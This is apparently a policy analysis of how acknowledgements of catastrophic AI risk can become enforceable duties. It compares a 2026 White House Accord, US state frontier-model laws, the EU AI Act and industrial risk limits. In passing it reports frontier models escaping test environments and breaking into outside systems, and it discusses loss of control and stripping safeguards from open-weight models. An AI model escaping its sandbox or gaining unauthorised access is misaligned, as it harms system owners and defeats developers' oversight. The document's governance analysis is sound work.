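# Turning Recognition of Catastrophic AI Risk into Enforceable Requirements

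## What separates acknowledging a risk from requiring its reduction

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk of very large harm from artificial intelligence. US state laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The concern is mainly about frontier models, the highly capable general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Someone might use such a model to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. A model might also act outside the limits its developer or user set, in a way they cannot promptly stop, which people in the field call loss of control.

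Since 2023, governments and AI companies have signed a series of documents that acknowledge catastrophic risks from AI, but few of these oblige anyone to reduce them. A signatory can agree that a risk exists while giving up almost nothing. A duty to reduce the risk has to specify who must act, by when, to what standard, and what happens if they don't, and each of these details gives somebody a reason to object.

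### What governments and companies have acknowledged

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, held in England in November 2023. It had 28 signatories, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. They agreed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and that these include misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and mitigating severe risks, before the next summit in February 2025. Each also promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be "deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks it could not keep below them.

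The summits also led to a scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025. The developers' own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The report describes the management of such risks as "largely voluntary" and, by design, recommends no policy.

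The fourth document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signing came after Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and after OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Trump called the Accord "morally binding".

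### Instruments, from the weakest to the strongest

A declaration records what governments jointly believe or hope, and no one can violate it unless it requires a specific action. Summit declarations, at least, have not been moving towards binding obligations. In February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that called for secure and trustworthy AI but contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The declaration emphasises "industry-led voluntary measures".

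In a voluntary commitment, a named company or state publicly promises to do something that no law requires it to do. Outsiders can notice a breach, but they may have no remedy. The Seoul commitments, the Accord, and the pledges that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies in 2023 are all voluntary commitments.

A technical standard is a published specification of how to do or test something, such as how to isolate a model while testing its hacking skills. It can be far more exact than any promise, but it is binding only if a law or contract requires it. A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. Under the EU AI Act, a provider may follow the code to show that it meets its legal duties. A provider that declines still has those duties and must show compliance another way.

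A statute binds even companies that never signed anything, as the first state laws on frontier models already do. A regulator's order comes last because it leaves the company the least discretion. An official with statutory power tells one company to do or stop one thing, though the order can go no further than the statute behind it. Companies make a similar kind of agreement with CFIUS, the US committee that screens foreign investment. The company negotiates the terms, but the committee has legal authority to impose conditions, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. Connor Martin, a former deputy director of the committee, applied that standard to the Accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in October 2026. He found promising ideas in it but nothing that compels a signatory to change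 its behaviour.

### The six parts of an enforceable requirement

An enforceable requirement must be specific as well as legally binding, since a legislature can pass a law too vague for anyone to apply. It needs six parts: a duty-holder who must act, the conduct or result they owe, a trigger that sets when they owe it, a test of compliance, a verifier who applies the test, and a sanction for failure.

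The annual car inspection in Great Britain has all six. The keeper of a car (duty-holder) must ensure that its brakes, tyres and lights are sound (result) once the car is three years old and every year after that (trigger). An inspection manual defines what counts as sound (test), an authorised garage examines the car (verifier), and a motorist who drives without a certificate risks a fine of up to £1,000 (sanction). Although the keeper pays the garage, the arrangement works reasonably well because the government publishes the manual, authorises the garage and can withdraw that authorisation.

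The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the one-page Accord, which describes four layers of control. First, the company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how far a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These controls are also meant to ensure that "models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

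The Accord's clause on unintended access comes closer than any other to specifying a result that someone could check, so it is a good test case for what separates a promise from a duty.

The signatories set no dates in September. On 3 December 2026 they met the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports these dates from the White House statement. The table compares the Accord and the December dates with the six parts.

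| Part | Accord, 29 September 2026 | Added on 3 December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Six signatories | The same six, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI | Every other developer |
| Conduct or result | Four layers of control; no unintended access | A roadmap for technical controls by 31 December; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Definitions of "robust", "alignment" and "unintended" |
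| Trigger | Training and deployment of frontier models | Calendar dates | A definition of a frontier model; events that make a new audit due |
| Test of compliance | Whether controls operate "as intended" | None beyond each company's internal standards | Shared test methods and a pass mark |
| Verifier | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | Team and auditor in place by 31 December; committee to "aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Auditor qualifications, a date for finishing the audit, publication, any public supervisor |
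| Sanction | None | None | All of it |

The list of duty-holders omits some companies represented at the White House meeting. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder among those who attended but did not sign. A legal commentator on Mondaq called the auditor both the Accord's most interesting feature and its principal weakness, because the company chooses and pays the auditor and no rule specifies who qualifies, what they test or who reads the result.

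The signatories made a promise, though a loose one. Martin objected that they wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers, two words that a government lawyer would strike out because nobody can prove them false. He found "will" only in the undertaking to meet regularly and establish standards. But he passed over the closing sentence, where the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That promise matters because, according to Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), the main legal hold on the signatories is the Federal Trade Commission's power to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

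Suppose that in March 2027 a signatory tests a model's hacking skills, and the model escapes the test environment and breaks into a hospital's server. The company could argue that it has not broken its commitment, because it intended the model to hack something, though not that server. It could also argue that it undertook only to implement controls meant to prevent such incidents. The break-in shows that the controls failed once, which is weaker than showing that the company never put robust controls in place. The external auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a weak control that works as designed would pass. The auditor reports to the board, and nothing in the Accord requires anyone to tell the hospital, the government or the public.

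The December statement also changed the promise. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the new wording, under which the controls are to ensure that models do not access systems "in unexpected ways". The word "hack" is gone, and the test is now "unexpected" rather than "unintended". A developer whose models have already escaped from several tests may expect another escape without intending it, and on a strict reading the new wording would excuse that escape. The change may just be loose drafting, but in a binding duty the choice between the two words would decide whether such a developer was in breach.

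### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

Companies have had longer to act on the Seoul commitments. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 companies with a published or announced safety framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The February 2026 edition gives the same number. All 12 are among the 20 companies that signed at Seoul or joined afterwards. They had done the easiest thing they promised, but over half did it only in 2025, the year of the deadline. Mistral, IBM, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu are among the signatories missing from the list.

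Counting documents overstates how well the companies have kept their promises, though. They had also promised to set thresholds of intolerable risk, but Bengio and colleagues found that many frameworks do not link a model's capabilities to real-world harm. Readers of these frameworks have to infer the threshold from the safeguards the company says it will apply.

The promise to stop development is the most important one and the hardest for an outsider to check. OpenAI's framework defines a "critical" level of danger at which the company pledged to pause development until it had better controls. After some of its models hacked their way out of a cybersecurity test, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) in July that OpenAI's models appeared to have crossed that level. The experts had nobody to appeal to, because OpenAI both wrote the definition and decides whether a model meets it.

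### Whether voluntary commitments are worth having

The most obvious advantage of commitments like the Accord is speed. The six companies signed it in a day, accepted dates nine weeks later and promised to have auditors in place within about three months of signing. Congress is still considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill with many of the same principles, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

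Voluntary promises also draw on developers' knowledge of their models, some of which regulators lack. The commentator on Mondaq warns that a rule prescribing every safeguard could soon be obsolete. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for proof may leave the public exposed. A company can revise a promise quickly, which is useful while nobody is sure which safeguards work.

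The promise can also serve as a first draft of a law. The Accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and a few jurisdictions have already written parts of them into law.

The main opposing argument is financial. Martin's Council on Foreign Relations article cites a leaked filing in which Anthropic reported an operating loss of $8 billion for 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion. For a company in that position, he argues, moving money and computing power towards safety makes business sense only when extra safety work brings in at least as much revenue as putting the same sum into more capable models, and the Accord does not change that calculation. Mehta in effect replies that safety does earn money, because a sceptical public will use only products it trusts.

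Mehta is probably right about the safeguards that customers can see. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures that show where content came from, such as watermarks, and worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Companies can advertise watermarks, but customers don't notice good security until it fails. Companies also have reason not to disclose their security measures, so the low score may partly reflect a lack of disclosure. If the pattern is real, it is worrying for catastrophic risk, because the most important safeguards tend to be expensive and hard for outsiders to see.

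Some of the Accord's signatories think voluntary promises are not enough. Two weeks before signing it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that regulating every frontier developer in the United States would be the most effective way to slow development until safeguards caught up, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk antitrust suits. Crowell & Moring note that plaintiffs have already filed such suits over the developers' alleged coordination to "pace" their work. A statute imposing the same duty on every developer would spare them most of that legal exposure.

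## Defining the harm and who is bound

The White House Accord applies only to the six companies that chose to sign it. A statute has to describe whom it binds and define the harm precisely enough for a court to tell a catastrophe from an ordinary accident. Three US states now do both in almost identical words. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, then an amendment in March 2026 that, according to Mondaq, adopted California's thresholds. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

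### What counts as catastrophic

In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The loss must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

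- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word.

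A risk qualifies as catastrophic only if it combines the loss with one of the listed causes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and a commentary on Mondaq mistakenly present the loss and the causes as alternatives, which would make every evasion of control a catastrophic risk. On the statute's wording, a model that escapes a test environment poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

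The list of causes also leaves gaps. Suppose a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, and hundreds of people die. The attack involves no weapon on the list, a human oversees it throughout, and the model never evades its user's control. This case may fall outside the definition, unless a court decides that a model tricked into ignoring its safeguards has evaded its developer's control. Expert help with a conventional bomb also seems to fall outside the definition.

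The statutes use the words "foreseeable and material" to set how likely the harm must be, but they attach no probability to them. This test is still broader than the one in an earlier version of the RAISE Act, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A 2% chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic is plainly material, but it would not make the pandemic probable. The casualty threshold has also changed. It was 100 serious injuries in the version before New York's legislature in June 2025, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. Both the old and new figures are political choices, and a developer has no scientific reason to treat 49 deaths differently from 51.

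Several exclusions narrow the definition further. A developer is not responsible for information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model), such as a textbook. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model caused in combination with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. "Property" includes intangible property, which could cover destroyed data, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. Without that exclusion, someone might argue that a product launch caused catastrophic damage by reducing a competitor's market value by $1 billion.

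### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale among the companies and users who depend on a model. The definition, quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), does not set a minimum number of casualties or list specific causes.

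This definition covers much more than the state definition. A model that gave thousands of companies the same discriminatory hiring advice could pose a systemic risk without injuring anyone. But the definition is vague, because a developer can't tell from it alone when an impact becomes "significant".

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission interprets this as a threshold that rises as the best models improve. This keeps the law focused on a few developers, but a model that could help somebody make a pathogen in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2029, when it may be far behind the most advanced models.

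### Selecting developers by compute

All three states and the EU pick out models mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The states' threshold is more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original run. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to 27 July 2026, keeps that figure.

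A common rule of thumb estimates the compute for the main training run:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust it. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those the rule counts only that fraction.) Two examples land close to the legal lines:

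- 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25
- 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens: 6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^25

The smaller model exceeds the EU threshold, while the larger one is about 1% below the state threshold and would exceed it if trained on 33.4 trillion tokens. A developer could deliberately stop just below a threshold, but because later training also counts, it could then do almost no further training on the model.

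The states then divide developers by revenue. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. But the main civil penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers, so smaller developers' duties lack the penalty that would make them enforceable.

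### Objections to counting compute

Legislators care about danger, which compute measures only indirectly. The clearest problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model can acquire much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. The European Commission partly addresses this by treating whatever a provider develops from its own large training run as the same model, which appears to include distilled versions. That rule doesn't cover distillation by another company. The state laws have no equivalent rule, so a distilled model trained from scratch with 10^25 operations would not be a frontier model even if the model it learned from was.

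The state laws explicitly count reinforcement learning toward the compute threshold, which weakens the objection based on it. But they count an operation used for reinforcement learning the same as one used for training on ordinary text, though the former may add more dangerous ability. Neither the state threshold nor the EU one includes compute used when the model is run, which is a bigger gap because a model can become much more capable when its operator lets it reason for hours or runs thousands of copies together.

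Better methods also reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. If that compute fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and the state laws would not cover its developer. Meanwhile, bigger budgets push more models above the threshold. The Mondaq commentary counts only a handful of models above 10^26 operations today but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models and burden the developers of harmless ones.

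The best reply is that compute thresholds are practical, because developers allocate compute before they start training and so know in advance whether the law will apply. The EU relies on this by requiring a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training has not finished. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but argues that it combines model size and data into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. A high threshold also spares small firms the cost of testing every model to prove that it is harmless. In SB 53's findings, the legislature gives this as an aim but acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks that need further legislation.

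These replies justify compute as a first filter, though not as the only test, and the EU uses it that way. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold lacks high-impact capabilities, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't escape classification by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe enough, which is sensible because the duties keep those safeguards in place. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and it must update the threshold when necessary. Recital 111 of the Act, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update, and calls for capability benchmarks alongside the threshold.

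California has a slower remedy. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

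### Capability, spending or the whole developer

Legislators have alternatives to compute, and they have already tried most of them.

| Basis | Where it appears | When a developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Three state laws; EU presumption | Before training | Misses small but capable models |
| Capability | EU classification and designation | After testing | A weak test makes a model look safe |
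| Spending on training | Early version of the RAISE Act | Before training, roughly | Moves with chip prices and accounting choices |
| Size of the developer | Revenue test in three state laws | At the end of the year | Misses rich laboratories with few sales |
| Official designation | June 2026 federal order | When the official decides | Hard to predict; open to political pressure |

A capability test comes closest to measuring what matters, but the result depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out the model's abilities. If the developer runs the test and a high score brings new duties, the developer has a reason not to try very hard.

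Spending is easier to measure but less stable. The RAISE Act originally covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York was right to remove the cost test, because falling compute prices could have exempted models that were no less dangerous. For example, if a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. If the rent halves, the same training run costs about $70 million and falls below the threshold.

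The federal government's June 2026 order on frontier models and cybersecurity has no compute threshold and, in Mondaq's account, leaves the director of the National Security Agency to determine which models it covers. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the White House chief of staff also has a role in designating them. Officials with access to classified tests may judge danger better than any formula, but developers can't plan around the order until those officials decide which models it covers. A separate order, signed on the same day as the Accord, called for a proposed federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Because the administration uses that term for all AI, defining it would not by itself single out the dangerous models.

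A law could instead cover a developer as a whole. The revenue test does this only in part, because it decides which developers have the heavier duties but requires their safety frameworks to cover only their frontier models. Revenue is also a poor measure of the ability to build something dangerous. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing is not "large" under the state laws unless an affiliate has enough revenue. Once a company has trained one frontier model, it would be safer to apply the relevant duties to all its models, including distilled ones. This would mean more work on models that pose little risk, so the approach suits a few basic duties better than a full set of assessments.

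### Hard cases

The state laws cover models that a company uses only internally. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from developing, storing and using a model, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training, even if it never releases a model. A large developer's framework must address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. The public learns less, because the developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes the model available to others.

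EU coverage is less complete because the AI Act applies to models that a provider places on the EU market. The Commission counts internal use as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model used only to help its developer design the next model might not be covered. The Accord has a similar gap. The Western Journal's text refers to companies "training and deploying" frontier models, so a company that only trains them could argue that it does not qualify.

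The state laws and the EU AI Act differ more sharply on models still in testing. The state laws already cover the developer at this stage, though lending a model to an outside evaluator does not count as deployment. Without that exception, a developer would have to publish a transparency report before anyone outside could help test the model. Illinois extends the exception to outside research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Yet the European Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins with its large training run and that risk assessment must continue throughout that lifecycle. The scope of the exclusion is disputed, which matters because the 2026 hacking incidents happened during tests.

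Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, get no general exemption from the state laws, though New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for academic research. The EU exempts some open-source providers from paperwork, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The definitions therefore cover the original developer well enough, but they do much less about people who download the model.

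Suppose a small company downloads an open-weight frontier model and spends a few thousand dollars training it to ignore its safeguards. The company has no duties in California or New York, where a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount of compute. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) also lists companies that only host models or build applications on them as outside the New York law. In the EU, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the safeguards clearly could, but the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, and the Commission says few modifications do. The test works for companies that substantially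 retrain a model, but it is poorly suited to catching those that make one dangerous at little expense.

The state laws are unclear about small harms that add up. If a model steals $10,000 from each of 150,000 people, the total is $1.5 billion, but the result under these laws depends on whether the thefts count as one incident or 150,000, and the laws don't define "incident". A single coordinated operation looks like one incident, but unrelated thefts by different users do not. Without the single-incident limit, the ordinary accidents of any product with a billion users might soon add up to a catastrophe. The EU's concept of systemic risk handles accumulated harm better because it includes effects that come from a model's reach.

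### Drafting the unintended-access clause

The catastrophic-risk definition would be the wrong trigger for the Accord's promise about hacking. In the hospital example, the model launched a cyberattack and evaded control, but it broke into one server and may have injured nobody. Its developer could argue that the break-in never posed a material risk of 50 casualties. A law meant to prevent larger attacks should apply to the unauthorised access itself, without requiring anyone to estimate how much harm could have followed.

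A workable draft might read:

> A frontier developer is any person who, alone or with affiliates, has used or begun to use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The duty covers every model the developer trains, tests or runs, released or not. A model gains unintended access when it enters, changes or uses a computer system, account or credential without permission from the person entitled to give it, or outside the written list of systems the developer approved before the task began. The developer's purpose and the model's instructions do not excuse the access.

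The draft sets no minimum revenue, because a break-in does the same damage regardless of the developer's revenue. It also covers distilled models and those still in testing. A regulator would need a power like the Commission's to add developers below the compute threshold. Even then, the draft would not cover someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers.

The owner's permission replaces the developer's intention as the main test. The hospital never agreed to the access, so it doesn't matter that the developer wanted the model to hack something else, or that somebody had told the model it was in a simulation. A company that hires a developer to probe its defences gives permission, and the access is lawful if its systems are on the list. Anyone may read a public web page, but a model that gets around a login or a block exceeds the owner's permission.

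The list makes breaches easier to prove, since an auditor can compare it with the model's activity logs. The list would be useless if a developer could write "the internet", so the law should require it to identify systems by name or owner, with a separate entry for ordinary browsing of public pages. Under a strict list, trivial errors will sometimes count as breaches, such as a model opening the wrong shared folder inside the company. The regulator could treat those as faults to record and fix, and reserve penalties for access to other people's systems or to the developer's own safety controls.

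## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Read literally, the Accord's promise about unintended access allows no failures, and a developer can be certain of having none only by never running the model. A duty merely to mitigate the risk is too weak, because a developer could meet it by installing a filter that stops one attack in ten. An enforceable duty has to state how much residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation, a developer may leave.

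A law can define acceptable risk in three ways. It can set a risk threshold, which is a level of probability and severity of harm above which an activity is unacceptable. It can set a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which stronger safeguards are required. Or it can set no threshold and require the developer to keep reducing risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

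### Limits in other hazardous industries

Regulators of chemical plants and aircraft have used risk thresholds for decades. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions. HSE treats risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. It usually requires no further action on risks in the bottom region. People tolerate risks in the middle region for their benefits, provided that the operator keeps the risks as low as reasonably practicable.

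For an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site, the top region begins at one in 5,000 a year. The figure reflects political judgment as well as engineering. HSE based its criteria on the risk that the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, posed to people living nearby. Parliament discussed the reports on the site, and ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable after improvements.

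The US Federal Aviation Administration limits aircraft to less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one per 114,155 years of flying. The table lists these limits beside the AI laws.

| Activity | Severity | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Major industrial site, Britain | 50 or more deaths in one accident | 1 in 5,000 a year |
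| Any hazard imposed on the public, Britain | Death of a given individual | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Aircraft, United States | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion flight hours |
| Frontier models, three US states | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None stated |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk, EU | Significant impact on the EU market | None stated |

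The state legislatures set almost the same severity threshold as HSE but did not specify a probability. A court can therefore tell which harms count as catastrophic, but not how unlikely a developer must make them.

The units in the table also affect how many accidents a limit allows. A limit per flight hour permits more crashes as people fly more, while a limit per site per year permits the same number of accidents however much the site produces. A limit per task would let the number of AI accidents grow with use, which is increasing quickly.

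HSE calls its numbers guidelines to interpret with common sense, and warns that the 50-death criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. A frontier model is at least as different from a chemical plant as those are, because it runs in thousands of places at once and its abilities change with each version. The British figure is a useful sign of what one democracy has tolerated from industry, but a legislature could not simply copy it.

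### Reducing risk as far as is reasonable

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* (since withdrawn) says an operator in the middle region must answer two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The operator must adopt any sensible measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance values a life saved at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, and mentions a suggestion that operators near the top of the region should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit.

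Suppose a measure halves the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 people, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. It saves an average of 0.0025 lives a year, worth about £4,100, so even with the factor of ten the operator needs to spend only about £41,000 a year. Now suppose an AI safeguard halves the yearly chance of an event that kills a million people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. It saves an average of 500 lives a year, and the same arithmetic would justify spending up to £8.25 billion a year.

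The main advantage of this approach is that the duty grows as safeguards improve. A company must adopt a better safeguard when one becomes affordable, even if it has already done enough to meet a fixed limit. But the duty still depends on estimates of probability, since a developer that put the original chance at 1 in 1,000,000 would owe a thousandth as much. HSE limits this difficulty by expecting every operator to follow established good practice whatever its risk estimate, but AI developers have much less established practice to follow.

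### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, because a developer can test what a model can do before it harms anyone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice, sorts models into tiers of ability. A model reaches tier 2 for biological and chemical threats when it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is a good choice because, if OpenAI compared each model only with the one before, many small gains in ability could add up to a dangerous model without any single gain looking significant.

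OpenAI also builds in a safety margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can rule that out. But a tier shows only when stronger safeguards are due, and the developer still has to decide how strong they must be. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". It describes severe harm in nearly the same terms as the state laws, though it leaves out serious injuries, and it doesn't say what probability of such harm is acceptable. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* is no more exact, requiring the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a highly capable model before deployment.

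Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates assessing residual risk from deciding whether to accept it. This is helpful because the first is a factual question and the second is a value judgement. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level.

Anthropic previously committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) drops that commitment, on the grounds that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The policy still pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. For a model that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause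 a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee that it will.

Anthropic now publishes risk reports that estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If its case depends largely on the claim that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve the report. This resembles HSE's middle region without the top one, so a large enough benefit, or a reckless enough competitor, could in principle justify any level of risk. However, if Anthropic clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.

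### The EU's duty to set acceptance criteria

The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) turns this kind of company practice into a procedure. For each main systemic risk, a company that signs the code must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method works. It must then add a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later gains in capability, and safeguards that people get around.

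The company may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take steps such as adding safeguards or withholding the model, and then assess the risks again. Before putting the model on the market, it must send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold.

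This is much stronger than the Accord, because a company that finds a risk unacceptable and carries on anyway has plainly broken the code. The weakness is that the company writes the criteria. It must estimate both probability and severity, but under the code it can give the estimate as "moderate" or as a percentage range multiplied by a sum in euros. Two companies could assess identical models, reach opposite conclusions and both follow the procedure correctly. A regulator could challenge a poor justification but would have no official number to compare it with.

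### Linking ability to risk

Campos and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, propose a way to connect the two kinds of threshold. A developer starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk it must not exceed. It then chooses key risk indicators, measurable signs of danger such as a score on a hacking test, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. Setting any two of the three determines the third.

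Their illustration, which they call fictional, uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model scores 60%, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They do not show how they got from the score to the 1%, and they concede in a footnote that such links are hard to establish with current methods.

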